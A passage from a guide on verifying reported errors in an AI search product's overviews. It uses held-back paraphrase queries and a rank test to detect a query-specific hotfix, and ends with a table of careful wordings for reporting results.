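On Thursday, the original query brings up no overview, while each of the 20 paraphrases still produces the error at least once. The rank test gives a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. Because the neighbouring queries produce errors and the controls behave normally, the best explanation is a hotfix aimed at the original wording.

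By the following Friday, the published queries are almost entirely clean, but the reserve paraphrases have an error rate of 41%, close to the 45% that the published ones had on the first Monday. Without the reserve, the tester might have announced a general repair. Of all 40 paraphrases, 18 are clean in every run, and all 18 are among the published ones. If the two halves still behaved alike, the probability of that split would be about 1 in 600 million.

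Only six of the 200 runs of published paraphrases show an overview. Three of those six contain the error, a share similar to the first Monday's 90 of 190. The tester's article could have caused this change without any action by the vendor, since it put the published wordings on the web next to a correct answer, but that should have corrected the overviews rather than removed most of them.

The tester can therefore conclude that the error was real, that the product stopped showing overviews for the original query by Thursday and for most of the published queries a week later, and that the fault remained after both changes. The tester can't tell from the data whether staff or software selected the queries. The tester now sends the vendor the reserve queries that failed.

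### Wording the result

A written result should give the dates, the number of runs of each query, how many runs showed an AI answer, and how many contained the error. It should also list every query tried, including those the tester dropped. Many readers will see only the headline or a one-line verdict, so even that should mention a possible hotfix.

| What the tester found | Suggested wording | Wording to avoid |
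|---|---|---|
| The original query is clean, and the tester ran nothing else | "Not reproduced in 20 runs on 14 May, after the vendor may have intervened" | "Debunked" |
| The original is clean, but paraphrases fail | "The reported query no longer produces the error, but 17 of 20 rewordings do" | "Fixed" |
| Every query is clean, and no reliable early copy exists | "We could not tell whether the error never appeared or the vendor has since removed it" | "The screenshot was fake" |
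| Every query is clean, and a reliable early copy exists | "The error appeared on 3 May. We found no sign of it in 60 related queries on 14 May" | "The vendor has solved the problem" |
| The AI answer is missing | "No AI answer appeared in 20 runs" | "The answer is now correct" |
| The answer is missing for the original only | "The results are consistent with a block aimed at this query" | "The vendor is hiding the truth" |
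| The error appears, but only after news coverage | "The product gave the reported answer on 14 May and cited an article about the original error" | "The original report is confirmed" |
| The vendor failed to reproduce the error | "The vendor says it could not reproduce the answer" | "The vendor says the report is false" |
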